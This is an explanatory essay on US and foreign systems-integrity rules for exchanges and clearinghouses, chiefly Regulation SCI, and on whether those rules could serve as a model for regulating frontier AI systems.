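# Systems integrity rules for exchanges and clearinghouses as a model for regulating frontier AI

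## Why regulators oversee the computers of exchanges, and why AI is compared with them

Stock exchanges and clearinghouses are private institutions whose computers carry nearly all trading in American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets, requires the most important of them to test those computers, control changes to their software, report failures and keep a working backup. These duties come from a 2014 rule, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), which replaced a voluntary programme the SEC had started in 1989.

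In 2026 AI developers, US officials and legal writers proposed that the United States regulate the most capable AI models along the lines of financial regulation. Most of their proposals concern who should write and enforce the rules. Regulation SCI is also part of financial regulation, but it covers how a company must run software that other people cannot easily do without.

### One share trade from order to settlement

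An exchange is a marketplace with its own rules. Brokers send it their customers' orders, and its software matches buyers with sellers. The exchange that lists a company's shares also runs the auctions that open and close each day's trading in them. Between those auctions, it competes with many other venues. In early 2013, thirteen US exchanges traded shares, and none had more than a fifth of the volume, according to the SEC's proposal for the rule, *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2013). Traders could also use alternative trading systems, which are private venues that match orders without registering as exchanges.

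Trading is spread over so many venues that nobody can find the best price by looking at just one. A securities information processor collects quotes and completed trades from all the venues and distributes them as a single market data feed. Nasdaq-listed shares had only one such processor when the SEC wrote its rule.

After two brokers agree on a price, either could fail before the shares and money change hands. A clearinghouse steps between them and guarantees that the trade will complete. For US shares, the clearinghouse is the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), part of the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC). A sister company, the Depository Trust Company (DTC), holds the securities and moves them between accounts.

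Suppose an investor orders 100 shares on a Tuesday. DTCC's *The Lifecycle of a Trade* describes the steps that follow. The broker passes the order to an exchange, which matches it and sends the details to NSCC. NSCC confirms them with the buying and selling firms and guarantees to complete the trade if either cannot pay or deliver. It then tells each firm what it owes overall in money and shares, and sends DTC the net positions. DTC moves the shares from the seller's account to NSCC's and then to the buyer's, while the firms' banks move the money. The trade settles on Wednesday because US trades have settled on the next business day since May 2024, as FINRA's *Understanding Settlement Cycles* explains. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the industry's own regulator of brokers, supervised by the SEC.

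Netting makes the volume manageable. A broker that bought shares for $50,000 during the day and sold others for $48,000 pays only the $2,000 difference. According to DTCC, netting reduced $1.77 trillion of trading on an average day in 2020 to just under $38 billion in payments. Brokers presumably keep cash on hand for the smaller amount, so if a clearinghouse stopped netting, they could be short of money as well as unsure what they owed.

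Who suffers from a fault depends on where along this path it occurs. If one exchange goes down, brokers can usually send their orders to another, unless the product trades nowhere else. When a software fault delayed the opening of the Chicago Board Options Exchange in April 2013, many options went on trading at rival exchanges, but options on the S&P 500 share index, which only Chicago listed, did not trade for more than three hours. The SEC's final rule, *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014), cites this case and a worse one from that August, when the data feed for Nasdaq's shares failed and trading in all of them stopped. Clearinghouses have even fewer substitutes. According to DTCC, virtually every share trade between US brokers goes through NSCC. DTCC as a group safeguards about 90 percent of all US securities. Clearinghouses are also linked to one another through the firms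 that use several of them, and to the payment systems through which they move cash and collateral.

### From a voluntary programme to a binding rule

The SEC's interest in these computers dates from the stock market crash of October 1987. Trading systems ran short of capacity, orders piled up unprocessed, and reports of completed trades arrived late. In a 1989 policy statement, the agency wrote that prices should move because investors had changed their expectations, not because breakdowns in trading systems had confused or frightened them. It asked exchanges to estimate the load their systems would face, to run stress tests, and to hire independent reviewers every year. In a second statement, in 1991, it asked them to notify the SEC of significant system changes and to report serious outages as they happened. The two statements made up the Automation Review Policy, under which SEC staff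 inspected participants' systems and sent them recommendations.

Every registered exchange and every active registered clearinghouse joined, but the SEC had no way to make them act on its inspectors' findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, cited participants that had not adequately dealt with the staff's recommendations, and in 2004 it urged the SEC to make compliance mandatory. A 1998 regulation had already imposed parts of the policy on alternative trading systems with a fifth or more of the trading in a security, but by 2013 none was that big.

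The SEC's proposal came in March 2013, eight and a half years after the auditors' report. By then trading had become almost entirely electronic, and there had been a series of very public failures in 2012. Systems problems disrupted the initial public offerings of Facebook and the exchange operator BATS, and the broker Knight Capital lost about $440 million after a faulty installation of trading software. Two days after the Knight failure, the SEC announced a public meeting of engineers and market executives. Several participants said that firms changed their code so often that they needed to test the changes far more thoroughly.

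The outages of 2013 happened while the SEC was reviewing 60 comment letters on its draft, and one outage influenced the final rule. The SEC wrote that the collapse of Nasdaq's data feed confirmed how much harm a single point of failure could do across a national market, and the final rule sets stricter requirements for a class of "critical SCI systems". The class includes clearing, opening and closing auctions, and the data feeds, as well as any other market function for which alternatives are "significantly limited or nonexistent". Many of the comment letters had asked for requirements graded by risk, so the outage was not the only reason for this change. Overall, the failures seem to explain the rule's timing better than its contents, since the statements of 1989 and 1991 had already included stress tests, independent reviews, and notices of changes and outages.

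The rule took effect in February 2015 and generally gave the institutions it binds, the "SCI entities", nine months to comply. These are mainly exchanges, clearinghouses, the processors that run the data feeds and the larger alternative trading systems. The rule does not cover ordinary brokers, so it does not reach the kind of system that failed at Knight. The SEC conceded that no measure, "regulatory or otherwise", could eliminate all outages.

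### The engineering vocabulary

*Capacity* is the load a system can carry while still working correctly. A market's load consists of messages (orders, cancellations, quotes and trade reports). In 2012 US exchanges together reached a daily peak of 4.47 million messages a second, a figure the SEC took from the trade press. A capacity stress test simulates loads at or above the highest the operator expects, to find out whether the system still produces correct results or only keeps running.

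*Change management* is the set of controls on changing a live system. An operator tests the new version, has someone approve it, releases it in stages, records what it did, and keeps the ability to return to the earlier version if the change is faulty (a rollback).

*Failover* means switching a service from its main system to a backup. Software makes the switch, and it can fail. In August 2013, a flaw in the code kept Nasdaq's data feed from moving to its backup. The *recovery time objective* is the longest time an operator intends a service to stay down. The SEC's rule sets a goal of two hours for critical systems after a wide-scale disruption. Only a test or a real outage can show whether an operator can meet its objective.

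*Availability* is the share of scheduled operating time during which a system works. The figure can mislead because one long halt, which leaves investors unable to trade, can lower it by the same amount as many brief ones. A stock market that opens for six and a half hours on 250 days has 1,625 scheduled hours a year. If it loses three of them in one afternoon, its availability is still 99.8 percent, the same as if it had lost about 43 seconds every day.

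All these terms concern systems that stop, slow down or break when someone changes them. Regulation SCI also covers the "systems compliance issue", in which a system runs but violates the law or the institution's own rules. In a case the SEC settled in 2014, the New York Stock Exchange had been sending its floor brokers information about closing orders earlier than its rules specified, although nothing had crashed. This category is directly relevant to AI because a chatbot may well give dangerous advice while all its servers are running and responding on time.

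### Frontier models and deployed systems

"Frontier" has no settled definition. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) use it for general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so the systems it covers change as the technology advances. Another definition covers any highly capable model that might threaten public safety. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this definition would eventually include models far behind the state of the art. Lawmakers tend to want a measurable criterion, usually the amount of computation used in training. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests starting at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but acknowledges that this measures the scale of training rather than what the model can do.

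People usually use AI through a deployed system, which combines a model with its operator's instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, the tools it can call and the servers it runs on. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. A developer can therefore change how a system behaves by editing an instruction or a filter, without changing the model. A rule that covered only new model releases would miss such changes, whereas an exchange's change controls apply to the whole live system.

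### The comparison

The 2026 debate has mostly been about copying FINRA. According to Thomas, Google proposed a similar body in June, and in July the press reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one that would answer to the SEC. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three companies now plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027 without government oversight, after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. That would give officials a smaller role than they had under the voluntary programme of 1989, in which SEC staff carried out the inspections.

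Critics of the idea also argue from financial history. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, allows self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, describes how the exchanges largely governed themselves after 1934 until Congress widened the SEC's powers over them in 1975. Its author expects a similar drift towards federal control if one private body gets broad powers over AI. These arguments are about who holds authority, not whether the operating duties in Regulation SCI would help in AI.

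One reason to apply those duties to AI developers is that private companies run both kinds of system and know them better than any agency does. Another premise is that AI developers, like exchanges, change their software often, so a system that passed its tests one month may behave differently the next. If that is true, controls on changes should matter at least as much as testing before release.

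It is much less clear whether AI systems have few substitutes. A business that loses access to one developer's model can in principle switch to another's, so it is more like a trader with a dozen exchanges to choose from than a broker with one clearinghouse. In practice, it may have built its tools and instructions around a single model, and switching could then take weeks. The answer probably varies by use, much as it did between options listed only in Chicago and other options.

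Regulators also oversee exchanges' computers because failures can harm outsiders. The SEC observed in 2013 that a trading venue may not recognise the full cost of a fault in its systems, because so much of the cost falls on other firms. A company in that position will spend too little on prevention unless someone makes it spend more, and the same argument largely applies to AI. But the harms may differ in kind. Exchanges can undo some of the damage afterwards. They and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices during the sudden crash of 6 May 2010. An April 2026 article in Lawfare, an online legal publication, argues for regulating AI in advance because its worst harms may be irreversible and impossible to compensate. If so, AI needs more prevention than exchanges do, and quick recovery, which is a large part of what Regulation SCI requires, would matter less.

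### What the evidence can show

Legal texts set out what an operator must do, sometimes to the hour, but they are poor evidence of whether operators comply. Reports on individual outages are the best source on what caused them, but they exist mainly for failures big enough to make the news, and the operator has often written the report itself, as Nasdaq and the Chicago Board Options Exchange did in 2013.

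Counting failures avoids the bias towards famous cases. But the count depends on what operators have to report, and a new reporting duty will raise it even while the systems improve. A fall in outages after 2015 would also be weak evidence that Regulation SCI caused it, because nobody can observe how American markets would have performed over the past decade without the rule.

Investigators can see a firm's internal records, so enforcement orders are unusually informative about what happened inside it. But the SEC chooses its cases, and the orders against the Chicago and New York exchanges in 2013 and 2014 were settlements, so no trial tested the facts in them. Incident reports about AI can show which kinds of failure occur, but estimating how often they occur also requires data on how much people use the systems and for what.

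## What the US securities rule requires, step by step

Regulation SCI consists of eight rules, numbered 1000 to 1007, and four contain most of the duties. Rule 1001 covers how an institution plans, tests and backs up its systems. Rule 1002 covers what it does when a system fails. Rule 1003 requires reports on changes and a yearly review, and Rule 1004 requires backup tests in which brokers take part. The current text, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Regulation SCI*, 2014), fills only a few pages. The SEC took almost 200 pages of the Federal Register to explain the rules, largely because it answered the comment letters point by point. Those answers show where it did and did not give way to the industry.

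### Who must comply, and for which systems

Registered stock exchanges, clearinghouses and the data-feed processors must comply regardless of size. The rule also applies to FINRA, the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (which writes the rules for dealers in local government bonds) and clearing firms that the SEC has exempted from registration on condition that they follow its technology policies. In 2013 the SEC estimated that its proposal would cover 44 institutions.

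According to eCFR, the rule covers an alternative trading system only if it has reached a volume threshold in at least four of the past six calendar months. For exchange-listed stocks, the threshold is either 1 percent of the average daily dollar volume in all such stocks, or 0.25 percent of that total combined with 5 percent of the volume in any single stock. A venue with 0.6 percent of all trading therefore misses the first test but is covered if it also handles 7 percent of the trading in one company's stock. For stocks outside the national market system, the threshold is 5 percent. A venue that crosses a threshold for the first time has six months to comply.

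These figures are far below the one-fifth share in the 1998 regulation, and operators of alternative systems objected. They argued that they had caused none of the recent big failures and that traders could easily go elsewhere if one of them broke down. The SEC replied that a clean record did not rule out a harmful failure in future, and that it wanted to prevent even faults too small to disrupt the whole market. The New York Stock Exchange wanted every such venue covered, and warned that some would hold down their volume to stay outside the rule. The SEC was content for them to do so, since a smaller venue could do less harm. It left out venues that trade only corporate or municipal bonds, where trading was slower and less automated, because it feared the cost of complying would discourage automation.

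A later amendment extended the rule to large "competing consolidators", private firms that combine the exchanges' data into their own feeds. In 2023 the SEC proposed covering more kinds of firms, but later withdrew the proposal.

Within each institution, the duties depend on what a system does. An ordinary "SCI system" directly supports trading, clearing and settlement, order routing, market data, market regulation or market surveillance, so payroll software is outside the definition. Critical systems are a subset with a faster recovery goal and wider notice of failures. They include the systems for clearing, auctions, the main data feeds, initial public offerings, market-wide trading halts and securities that trade on only one exchange. The definition also has a general clause on functions with few or no substitutes, which the SEC wrote for technology that did not yet exist. In 2014 the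 SEC knew of no system that was critical only under that clause.

An "indirect SCI system" is any other system that an intruder could probably use to threaten an SCI system, such as an office email server on a poorly separated network. Only the duties on security and intrusions apply to it. An institution that properly separates its market systems from its other systems has no indirect SCI systems, which the SEC intended as an incentive to separate them.

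The rule applies to a system even when a contractor runs it. DTCC, BATS and several others asked the SEC to exclude such systems, partly because vendors might refuse to disclose how their proprietary software worked. The SEC refused because institutions could have used the exclusion to escape the rule by outsourcing. If a vendor will not supply the information an exchange needs in order to comply, the exchange has to reconsider using that vendor.

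### Capacity, recovery and backup tests

Rule 1001(a) requires written policies that give systems adequate "capacity, integrity, resiliency, availability, and security". At a minimum, the policies must provide for:

- estimates of the capacity the institution needs now and will need later
- periodic capacity stress tests
- a programme to keep its development and testing methods up to date
- regular reviews and tests for vulnerabilities, including in backup systems
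- plans for backup and recovery
- standards for the handling of market data
- monitoring to detect possible failures.

The institution must also review from time to time whether the policies work, and promptly correct any defects.

The rule's text in the eCFR sets no frequency for stress tests and does not specify how far above the expected peak they should go. One commenter suggested a test every quarter, with each material change, or whenever the capacity a system needed had risen by 10 percent. SIFMA, a trade association of securities firms, thought that monitoring the load would be cheaper than testing. The SEC thought monitoring could show when a test was due but could not replace it, because only a stress test challenges a system's limits. It left the timing to each institution because their systems differ so much. That reason is sensible, but leaving the timing open means an outsider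 cannot tell from the rule whether an exchange that tests once a year is complying.

The backup requirement is more concrete. An institution's plans must include "geographically diverse" backup facilities and be reasonably designed to meet the two-hour goal for critical systems and to resume trading by the next business day. The rule sets no minimum distance between sites. The SEC expects the primary and backup sites not to depend on the same transport, telecommunications, water or electricity, but it allows sites that the same staff can reach. Some trading firms and exchanges thought that not every exchange needed a second site, because orders could go to a rival. The SEC answered that a regional disaster could disable many exchanges at once, which might leave too few rivals to take the orders.

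The 2013 draft required institutions to "ensure" recovery within these times. DTCC objected that financial regulators had treated two hours as a target in earlier guidance, and that it might be out of reach in some emergencies. The SEC agreed and made both times goals, which its inspectors use to judge the plan. It also extended the two-hour goal from clearing and settlement to all critical systems, so the final version was looser for clearinghouses but stricter for the operators of auctions and data feeds. Surveillance systems generally have no recovery goal, since trading can restart without them.

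Both goals apply only after a "wide-scale disruption", such as a natural disaster or an attack. The rule sets no recovery time for an ordinary software fault at one exchange. The exchange only has to devote adequate resources to fixing it "as soon as reasonably practicable".

A backup exchange is useless unless brokers can connect to it, and some commenters warned that brokers were reluctant to pay for a connection they would seldom use. To address this problem, Rule 1004 requires each institution to identify the smallest group of members it would need to keep a fair and orderly market running from its backup. At least once every 12 months, the institution must make those members help test whether the backup works and how well it performs, and it must coordinate the tests with other institutions across the industry. The final rule reduced the number of members who have to take part. The SEC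 also made clear that brokers' connections to the backup site did not have to be as fast as their connections to the main one.

### Controls on software changes

Rule 1001(b) requires an institution's policies to provide for testing every SCI system, and any change to one, before it goes live, and to include internal controls over changes. Small changes are not exempt. The rule does not mention staged releases or rollbacks, so an exchange can install a tested change everywhere at once without breaking the rule's express terms, although the exchange's own policies may forbid it.

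These requirements are in the part of the rule about obeying the law, alongside other duties with the same purpose. The institution must have a plan for people who know the securities laws and its own rules to assess how its systems function. It must also have a plan for its engineers and regulatory staff to consult each other on designing, testing and changing systems. A test designed only by engineers could easily miss a fault like the New York exchange's early release of closing-order information.

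The SEC's 2013 proposal would have required policies to ensure that systems "operate in the manner intended". The final rule, which the SEC described as more focused, only requires policies to ensure that systems comply with the Securities Exchange Act, the regulations under it and the institution's own rules. The difference is probably modest for an exchange, because its rules describe in detail how trading should work, and software that malfunctions will often violate one of them. The final rule also omits the proposal's provision for periodic testing of systems after a change has gone live.

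The SEC made a bigger concession on how institutions notify it of system changes. The 2013 draft would have required them to tell the SEC about each material change 30 days in advance, except in urgent cases, and to report on progress twice a year. The final rule instead requires a report within 30 days of the end of each quarter, listing the material changes the institution completed, began or planned in the previous, current and next quarters. The SEC also dropped its own definition of a material change, so each institution now sets its own reasonable criteria. Many commenters had complained about the cost of the reporting duties. The SEC said the switch to quarterly reports was one of the changes that narrowed the rule and cut its costs without giving up its aims.

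The SEC may now learn of a change only after it takes effect. Suppose an exchange decides in February 2026 to install new opening-auction software on 13 April. Its previous quarterly report was due on 30 January, before the decision, and its next is due on 30 April, so the first written notice may reach the SEC 17 days after the software goes live. Under the 2013 draft, the SEC would have known by mid-March. Neither version would have required the SEC to approve the change, but with a month's notice its staff could have asked about the tests first.

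After objections, the SEC also excluded development and test systems, which the 2013 draft had treated as SCI systems. Under the draft, an exchange might have had to report a crash of trial software in its laboratory as a systems disruption. The New York Stock Exchange, FINRA, DTCC and others objected that such failures have little or no effect on the market, and that test systems exist to find faults before customers do. DTCC suggested that the SEC instead require institutions to correct errors and test the corrections before release. The Options Clearing Corporation accepted that the rule should apply if a problem in a test environment spread to a live system.

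The SEC excluded test systems from the definition of SCI systems mainly because institutions might test less thoroughly if they had to report each failure in testing, and that reasoning seems right. Institutions must still keep their testing methods current. The yearly review can cover those methods, and SEC inspectors can examine them. A test system that is not properly separated from live systems can also count as an indirect SCI system, which makes it subject to the rule's security duties.

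### What happens after a failure

Rule 1002 applies to systems disruptions, systems compliance issues and intrusions. The 2013 draft listed seven kinds of disruption, including any failure to meet a service agreement and any queue of data long enough to affect normal service. Exchanges and clearinghouses replied that queues are normal in most systems, and that a private contract may demand more than a regulator would. The final rule defines a disruption as an event that "disrupts, or significantly degrades, the normal operation" of an SCI system. Scheduled maintenance does not count. A main system failure may not count either if the backup takes over smoothly, although the SEC noted that an institution could decide that running without a backup is not normal operation.

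Many firms wanted the definition to cover only material events. The SEC refused, because a fault that looks trivial may turn out to cause a serious one, and small faults at several institutions may form a pattern that none of them can see. Instead, it made the reporting duties depend on how serious the event is.

The reporting clock starts when the senior manager responsible for the system, or that manager's delegate, has "a reasonable basis to conclude" that an event has occurred. In the SEC's proposal, it started when responsible staff became aware of the event. Commenters objected that one employee's awareness could trigger the duties, and the final rule gives the decision to senior managers. In return, institutions must monitor their systems and have procedures for passing problems up quickly. Deadlines that run from the manager's conclusion still don't count the time since an engineer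 first suspected a problem.

Suppose the new auction software goes live on 13 April as planned, and the next morning it calculates wrong opening prices for 40 shares. The table applies the deadlines in eCFR's *Obligations related to SCI events* to this case.

| Date in 2026 | What happens and what the exchange owes |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 14 April, 9:30 a.m. | The auction produces wrong prices. Engineers investigate and alert the responsible manager. |
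| Tuesday 14 April, 9:50 a.m. | The manager concludes that an SCI event has occurred. The exchange must start corrective action, notify the SEC immediately and promptly inform its members. |
| Wednesday 15 April, 9:50 a.m. | The written notice to the SEC is due, 24 hours after the manager's conclusion. |
| Until the case closes | The exchange sends the SEC regular updates and corrects anything materially wrong in its earlier notices. |
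| Thursday 14 May | The investigation is still open, so an interim report is due, 30 calendar days after the event. |
| Wednesday 3 June | The exchange closes its investigation, having already fixed the fault. |
| Wednesday 10 June | The final report is due, five business days later. |

If the exchange had closed its investigation on Thursday 23 April, it would have owed a final report by 30 April and no interim report. The 30-day deadline runs from the event, so reaching an internal conclusion slowly does not postpone it.

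The exchange must provide more detail with each report. The immediate notice does not have to go on the SEC's electronic form. The 24-hour notice must describe the event and name the affected systems, along with any estimates the exchange has of the impact and repair time. The final report must include an analysis of which parties may have lost money or suffered other losses, how many there were, and roughly how much they lost in total.

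The exchange also notifies its members, first telling them which system has failed and summarising the event. As it learns more, it adds a detailed description, an estimate of who is affected and the progress of the repair. An opening auction is a critical system, so in this case the notice goes to every member. After a less serious failure in an ordinary system, the exchange need only notify members whom the event may have affected. An institution may hold back news of an intrusion if publishing it would probably compromise security or an investigation, but it must record its reasons. Exchanges do not have to notify members when surveillance systems fail. The New York Stock Exchange had warned that announcing these failures could show wrongdoers when nobody was monitoring the market.

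Rule 1002 does not require an announcement to the general public, and the SEC keeps the reports confidential as far as the law allows. Outside researchers therefore mostly cannot use the detailed records of failures that the rule produces.

Events with little or no impact follow a much lighter procedure. If a quote server freezes for a few seconds on 14 April without affecting anyone, the exchange keeps a record and includes the event in a quarterly summary, due by 30 July. The 2013 draft would have required a report on every event, however small. According to eCFR, the quarterly summary covers trivial disruptions and intrusions but not trivial compliance issues, which stay in the institution's own records. The institution itself estimates the impact, and the SEC expects the summaries to help it check whether events are classified correctly. Because the summaries omit compliance issues, SEC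 staff would have to inspect the institution's records to check those.

### The yearly review

Rule 1003 requires the institution to review its compliance at least once every calendar year. Reviewers assess the risks to its systems and the design and effectiveness of its internal controls, including those on software development. They must be "objective personnel" with suitable experience, but they need not be outsiders like the independent reviewers of the 1989 policy. Senior managers receive the report within 30 days after the review ends. The board and the SEC receive it, with any response from the managers, within another 60 days.

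Two parts of the review can happen less often. Penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the systems, are due at least every three years. Reviews of surveillance systems are due at intervals that depend on the risk, but also at least every three years. An exchange could change its software many times between penetration tests, so the testing that Rule 1001 requires before each change has to catch most new weaknesses.

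The 2013 draft would also have given SEC representatives reasonable access to institutions' systems. The SEC dropped this provision after commenters objected, concluding that its existing power to examine institutions and the rule's record-keeping duties were together enough. Exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies follow a separate record-keeping rule, while the other institutions must keep their compliance records for at least five years.

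### Reasonable policies, recognised standards and personal liability

Almost all the duties in Rule 1001 require policies "reasonably designed" to achieve a result, rather than the result itself. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thought the minimum requirements were too vague to improve anything, while exchanges and trading firms thought they were too prescriptive. Several firms also feared that the SEC would treat every outage as proof of bad policies. The SEC answered that a failure may be evidence that a policy was unreasonable but does not prove it.

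Whether an exchange has violated Rule 1001 therefore depends on its policies, not on whether it had an outage or how long the outage lasted. Other US law requires exchanges to follow their own rules, so an exchange with sound policies may still be liable when its software breaks one. But to enforce Rule 1001, the SEC has to show what was wrong with the institution's preparation, so it needs to see internal records.

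The rule gives firms some of the certainty they wanted about what counts as reasonable. Policies under Rule 1001(a) are presumed to be reasonably designed if they are consistent with "current SCI industry standards". The eCFR defines these as information technology practices that are widely available to professionals in finance and come from a US government body, an association of such bodies or a widely recognised organisation. An institution may depart from these standards, but it must then defend its policies on their merits.

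In 2013 the SEC proposed a list of suitable publications, called Table A, covering nine areas such as capacity planning and physical security. It also proposed that the standards be free. Clearinghouses and standards organisations objected that price did not indicate quality, and one clearinghouse warned that firms might use outdated documents. BATS criticised a government guide on the list for favouring "waterfall" development, in which a team completes each stage before it starts the next. Financial firms more often used "agile" methods, which are more flexible. A group of exchanges feared that inspectors would use the table as a checklist even as technology changed.

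The SEC dropped the requirement that standards be free and moved the list into staff guidance, which is easier to update. It also stressed that institutions could use other standards or combine several. It hoped that standards specific to the securities industry would follow, since several commenters had pointed out that the industry had not yet agreed on any. The presumption gives institutions a fairly safe way to comply, but it makes the rule's technical quality depend partly on documents that other organisations write.

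No such presumption exists for Rule 1001(b), which covers software changes and legal compliance. The SEC found no published standards on systems compliance that suited all the institutions. Its draft had instead offered them a safe harbour, which protected them from liability if their policies contained certain elements and they followed those policies. Better Markets opposed this, saying firms could invoke it too easily. The New York Stock Exchange wanted it strengthened so that the SEC could punish only intentional, reckless or repeated violations, or a failure to act after a written warning. Another commenter called the draft circular because it protected reasonable policies only if they were reasonable.

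The SEC removed the safe harbour for institutions and made most of its elements compulsory, so the final rule is stricter than the draft on this point. It reasoned that a fixed list would give institutions little incentive to keep improving. It also rejected immunity for firms that reported their own violations, because it wanted them to prevent problems as well as report them.

Individual employees kept their protection. They do not count as having aided an institution's violation of Rule 1001(b) if they reasonably carried out the duties its policies assigned them and had no reasonable cause to believe that the policies for the systems in their charge fell materially short of the rule. An engineer who follows the exchange's release procedure is therefore safe from that charge even if the SEC later finds the procedure inadequate, unless the engineer had good reason to know that it was.

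## What derivatives, clearing and foreign rules add

Regulation SCI leaves much to each institution's judgement. Other regulators of exchanges and clearinghouses have decided some points differently, and a few have set numerical requirements for them.

### Earlier notice and more frequent tests in US derivatives markets

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US markets in futures and swaps, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or an interest rate. It has separate "system safeguards" rules for futures exchanges and for clearinghouses.

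Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements*, an exchange must give CFTC staff "timely advance notice" of any material change that may affect the reliability, security or capacity of its systems, and clearinghouses have the same duty. If the auction software in the earlier example belonged to a futures exchange, the exchange would have to notify the CFTC before 13 April, rather than up to 17 days afterwards. The rules do not define "timely", whereas the SEC's abandoned draft specified 30 days. CFTC staff do not have to approve the change.

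The CFTC's rules are also more specific than Regulation SCI about the problems a system change might cause. An operator's capacity planning must consider whether a planned change could reduce capacity, so the operator cannot treat load testing and change control as separate jobs. Its quality assurance must include regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests on new software to check that existing functions still work. Regulation SCI requires tests before release but does not name regression testing.

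The SEC's Regulation SCI makes following published standards optional, but the CFTC requires futures exchanges and their clearinghouses to follow "generally accepted standards and best practices". For exchanges, this was only a recommendation until *System Safeguards Testing Requirements* (2016) made it mandatory. The rule does not say which standards to follow, so the duty is stricter than the SEC's but not much more specific.

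The CFTC sets minimum frequencies for security tests. An exchange with at least 5 percent of the volume on all CFTC-regulated exchanges must test for vulnerabilities every quarter and run penetration tests every year, whereas the SEC requires penetration tests only every three years. Outside contractors must carry out the yearly test that simulates an attack from outside, and they must check the exchange's most important controls at least every three years. Smaller exchanges can set their own frequencies, but small clearinghouses can't, which worried J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who voted for the clearinghouse rule in 2016. The Minneapolis Grain Exchange had warned that the draft would probably double or triple its costs. The CFTC relaxed the draft, for example by requiring tests of key controls every three years instead of every two. Neither rule fixes how often an operator must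 run a capacity stress test.

The operator must document every weakness the tests reveal, decide whether to fix it or accept the risk, and record that decision. Senior managers and the board must review the test results. After a failure, an inspector can use the operator's records to find out whether it knew of the weakness and accepted the risk.

The CFTC is less demanding than the SEC about reports of failures. Operators must report serious malfunctions "promptly", with no limit in hours. Clearinghouses need only report events that materially impair their systems or are significantly likely to. In 2023 the CFTC considered making them report every malfunction, however small. Better Markets supported the idea, but CME, ICE and other clearing businesses, along with Google, objected that many trivial reports would distract from the serious ones. The CFTC dropped the plan. It also declined a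 suggestion to have minor events reported quarterly, much as the SEC's rule does, saying it had not had the opportunity to consult on such alternatives. As a result, it has less chance than the SEC of spotting a pattern among small faults. The CFTC also kept the word "promptly", which Better Markets had called vague, because its staff had had no problems with the timing of notices.

The clearinghouse rule is strictest on recovery. Most clearinghouses must be able to resume work by the next business day. Those whose failure could threaten the wider financial system, and others that opt in to the same regime, must have the plans and resources to resume within two hours of "any disruption including a wide-scale disruption". This two-hour requirement, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *System safeguards for systemically important derivatives clearing organizations*, was still in force in February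 2026. Unlike the SEC's two-hour goal, it also covers a software fault inside one building.

Futures exchanges generally have until the next business day to recover, although the rules provide for a stricter tier of "critical financial markets". A company that runs both exchanges and a clearinghouse can therefore have two recovery objectives. CME Group, for example, runs four futures exchanges and describes itself as a systemically important clearinghouse. Its November 2025 outage stopped futures trading for about ten hours, which would exceed a two-hour objective but meet a next-day one.

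A clearinghouse may hire a contractor to run its systems, but it keeps "complete responsibility" for any failure to meet the rules. It must employ people who know enough to supervise the contractor, and its tests must show that its own resources work together with the contractor's. The CFTC, like the SEC, regulates suppliers mostly through the institutions that hire them.

US regulators have not extended these duties much beyond market institutions. In September 2025 the CFTC (2025) withdrew its 2024 proposal for a resilience framework covering futures brokers and swap dealers. The SEC had already withdrawn its own plan to widen Regulation SCI.

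### Principle 17: two hours, and settlement the same day

The two-hour objective for clearinghouses is also part of an international standard, the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, which a committee of central banks and the International Organization of Securities Commissions published in 2012. The principles apply to clearinghouses, payment systems and securities depositories, but not to exchanges, and they take legal effect only when national authorities adopt them. In 2013 the CFTC adopted extra requirements for important clearinghouses and described them as consistent with the principles.

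Principle 17, on operational risk, requires a continuity plan with a second site, designed so that critical computer systems can resume within two hours of a disruption. The plan must also enable the operator to complete settlement by the end of that day, even in extreme circumstances. Regulation SCI has no equivalent settlement requirement.

A clearinghouse can meet one objective and miss the other. Suppose it fails at 11 a.m. and restarts at 12.30 p.m., but its records of the morning's trades are damaged and it cannot work out what each member owes until the next day. It has met the two-hour objective because its machines are running again, but it has missed the end-of-day objective, which is more important because it measures the result that outsiders depend on. If it instead restarts at 4 p.m. with sound records and settles everything by evening, it has missed the two-hour objective,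 but its members receive the money and shares they were counting on.

After a cyberattack, a fast restart can spread corrupted data to other institutions. In their 2016 guidance on cyber resilience, the two international bodies kept the two-hour objective but told operators to use judgement about restarting if doing so would increase the risk to themselves or others.

### A number for capacity in the EU

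Neither US regulator specifies how much spare capacity an exchange needs. The EU does in Delegated Regulation 2017/584, a technical standard for trading venues that took effect in January 2018. It requires a venue's trading systems to handle at least twice the highest number of messages per second recorded in the previous five years, without outages or errors in matching trades. Incoming and outgoing messages both count, so a single order may add several to the total: the order itself, the venue's acknowledgement and the update to its published prices.

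Suppose a venue's busiest second in the past five years brought 140,000 messages. Its systems must be able to handle twice that, or 280,000 a second. Then a market shock brings 200,000 messages in one second. The systems cope, since this is only 71 percent of the required capacity, but the new record raises the minimum to 400,000. If the venue had built exactly the old minimum, it now needs 43 percent more capacity. It must assess whether its systems are still adequate and tell its regulator what expansion it plans and when. If nothing exceeds the new record for five years, the shock drops out of the calculation and the minimum falls again.

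An outsider with the venue's message logs and test results could check compliance in an afternoon, which nobody could do if the rule only required "adequate" capacity. But the multiple of two is a convention, and a surge to three times the old record would exceed the required minimum capacity. Counting messages by the second also hides short bursts. If 200,000 messages arrive in the first tenth of a second and none in the rest, they briefly arrive at a rate of 2 million a second, but the official count is 200,000.

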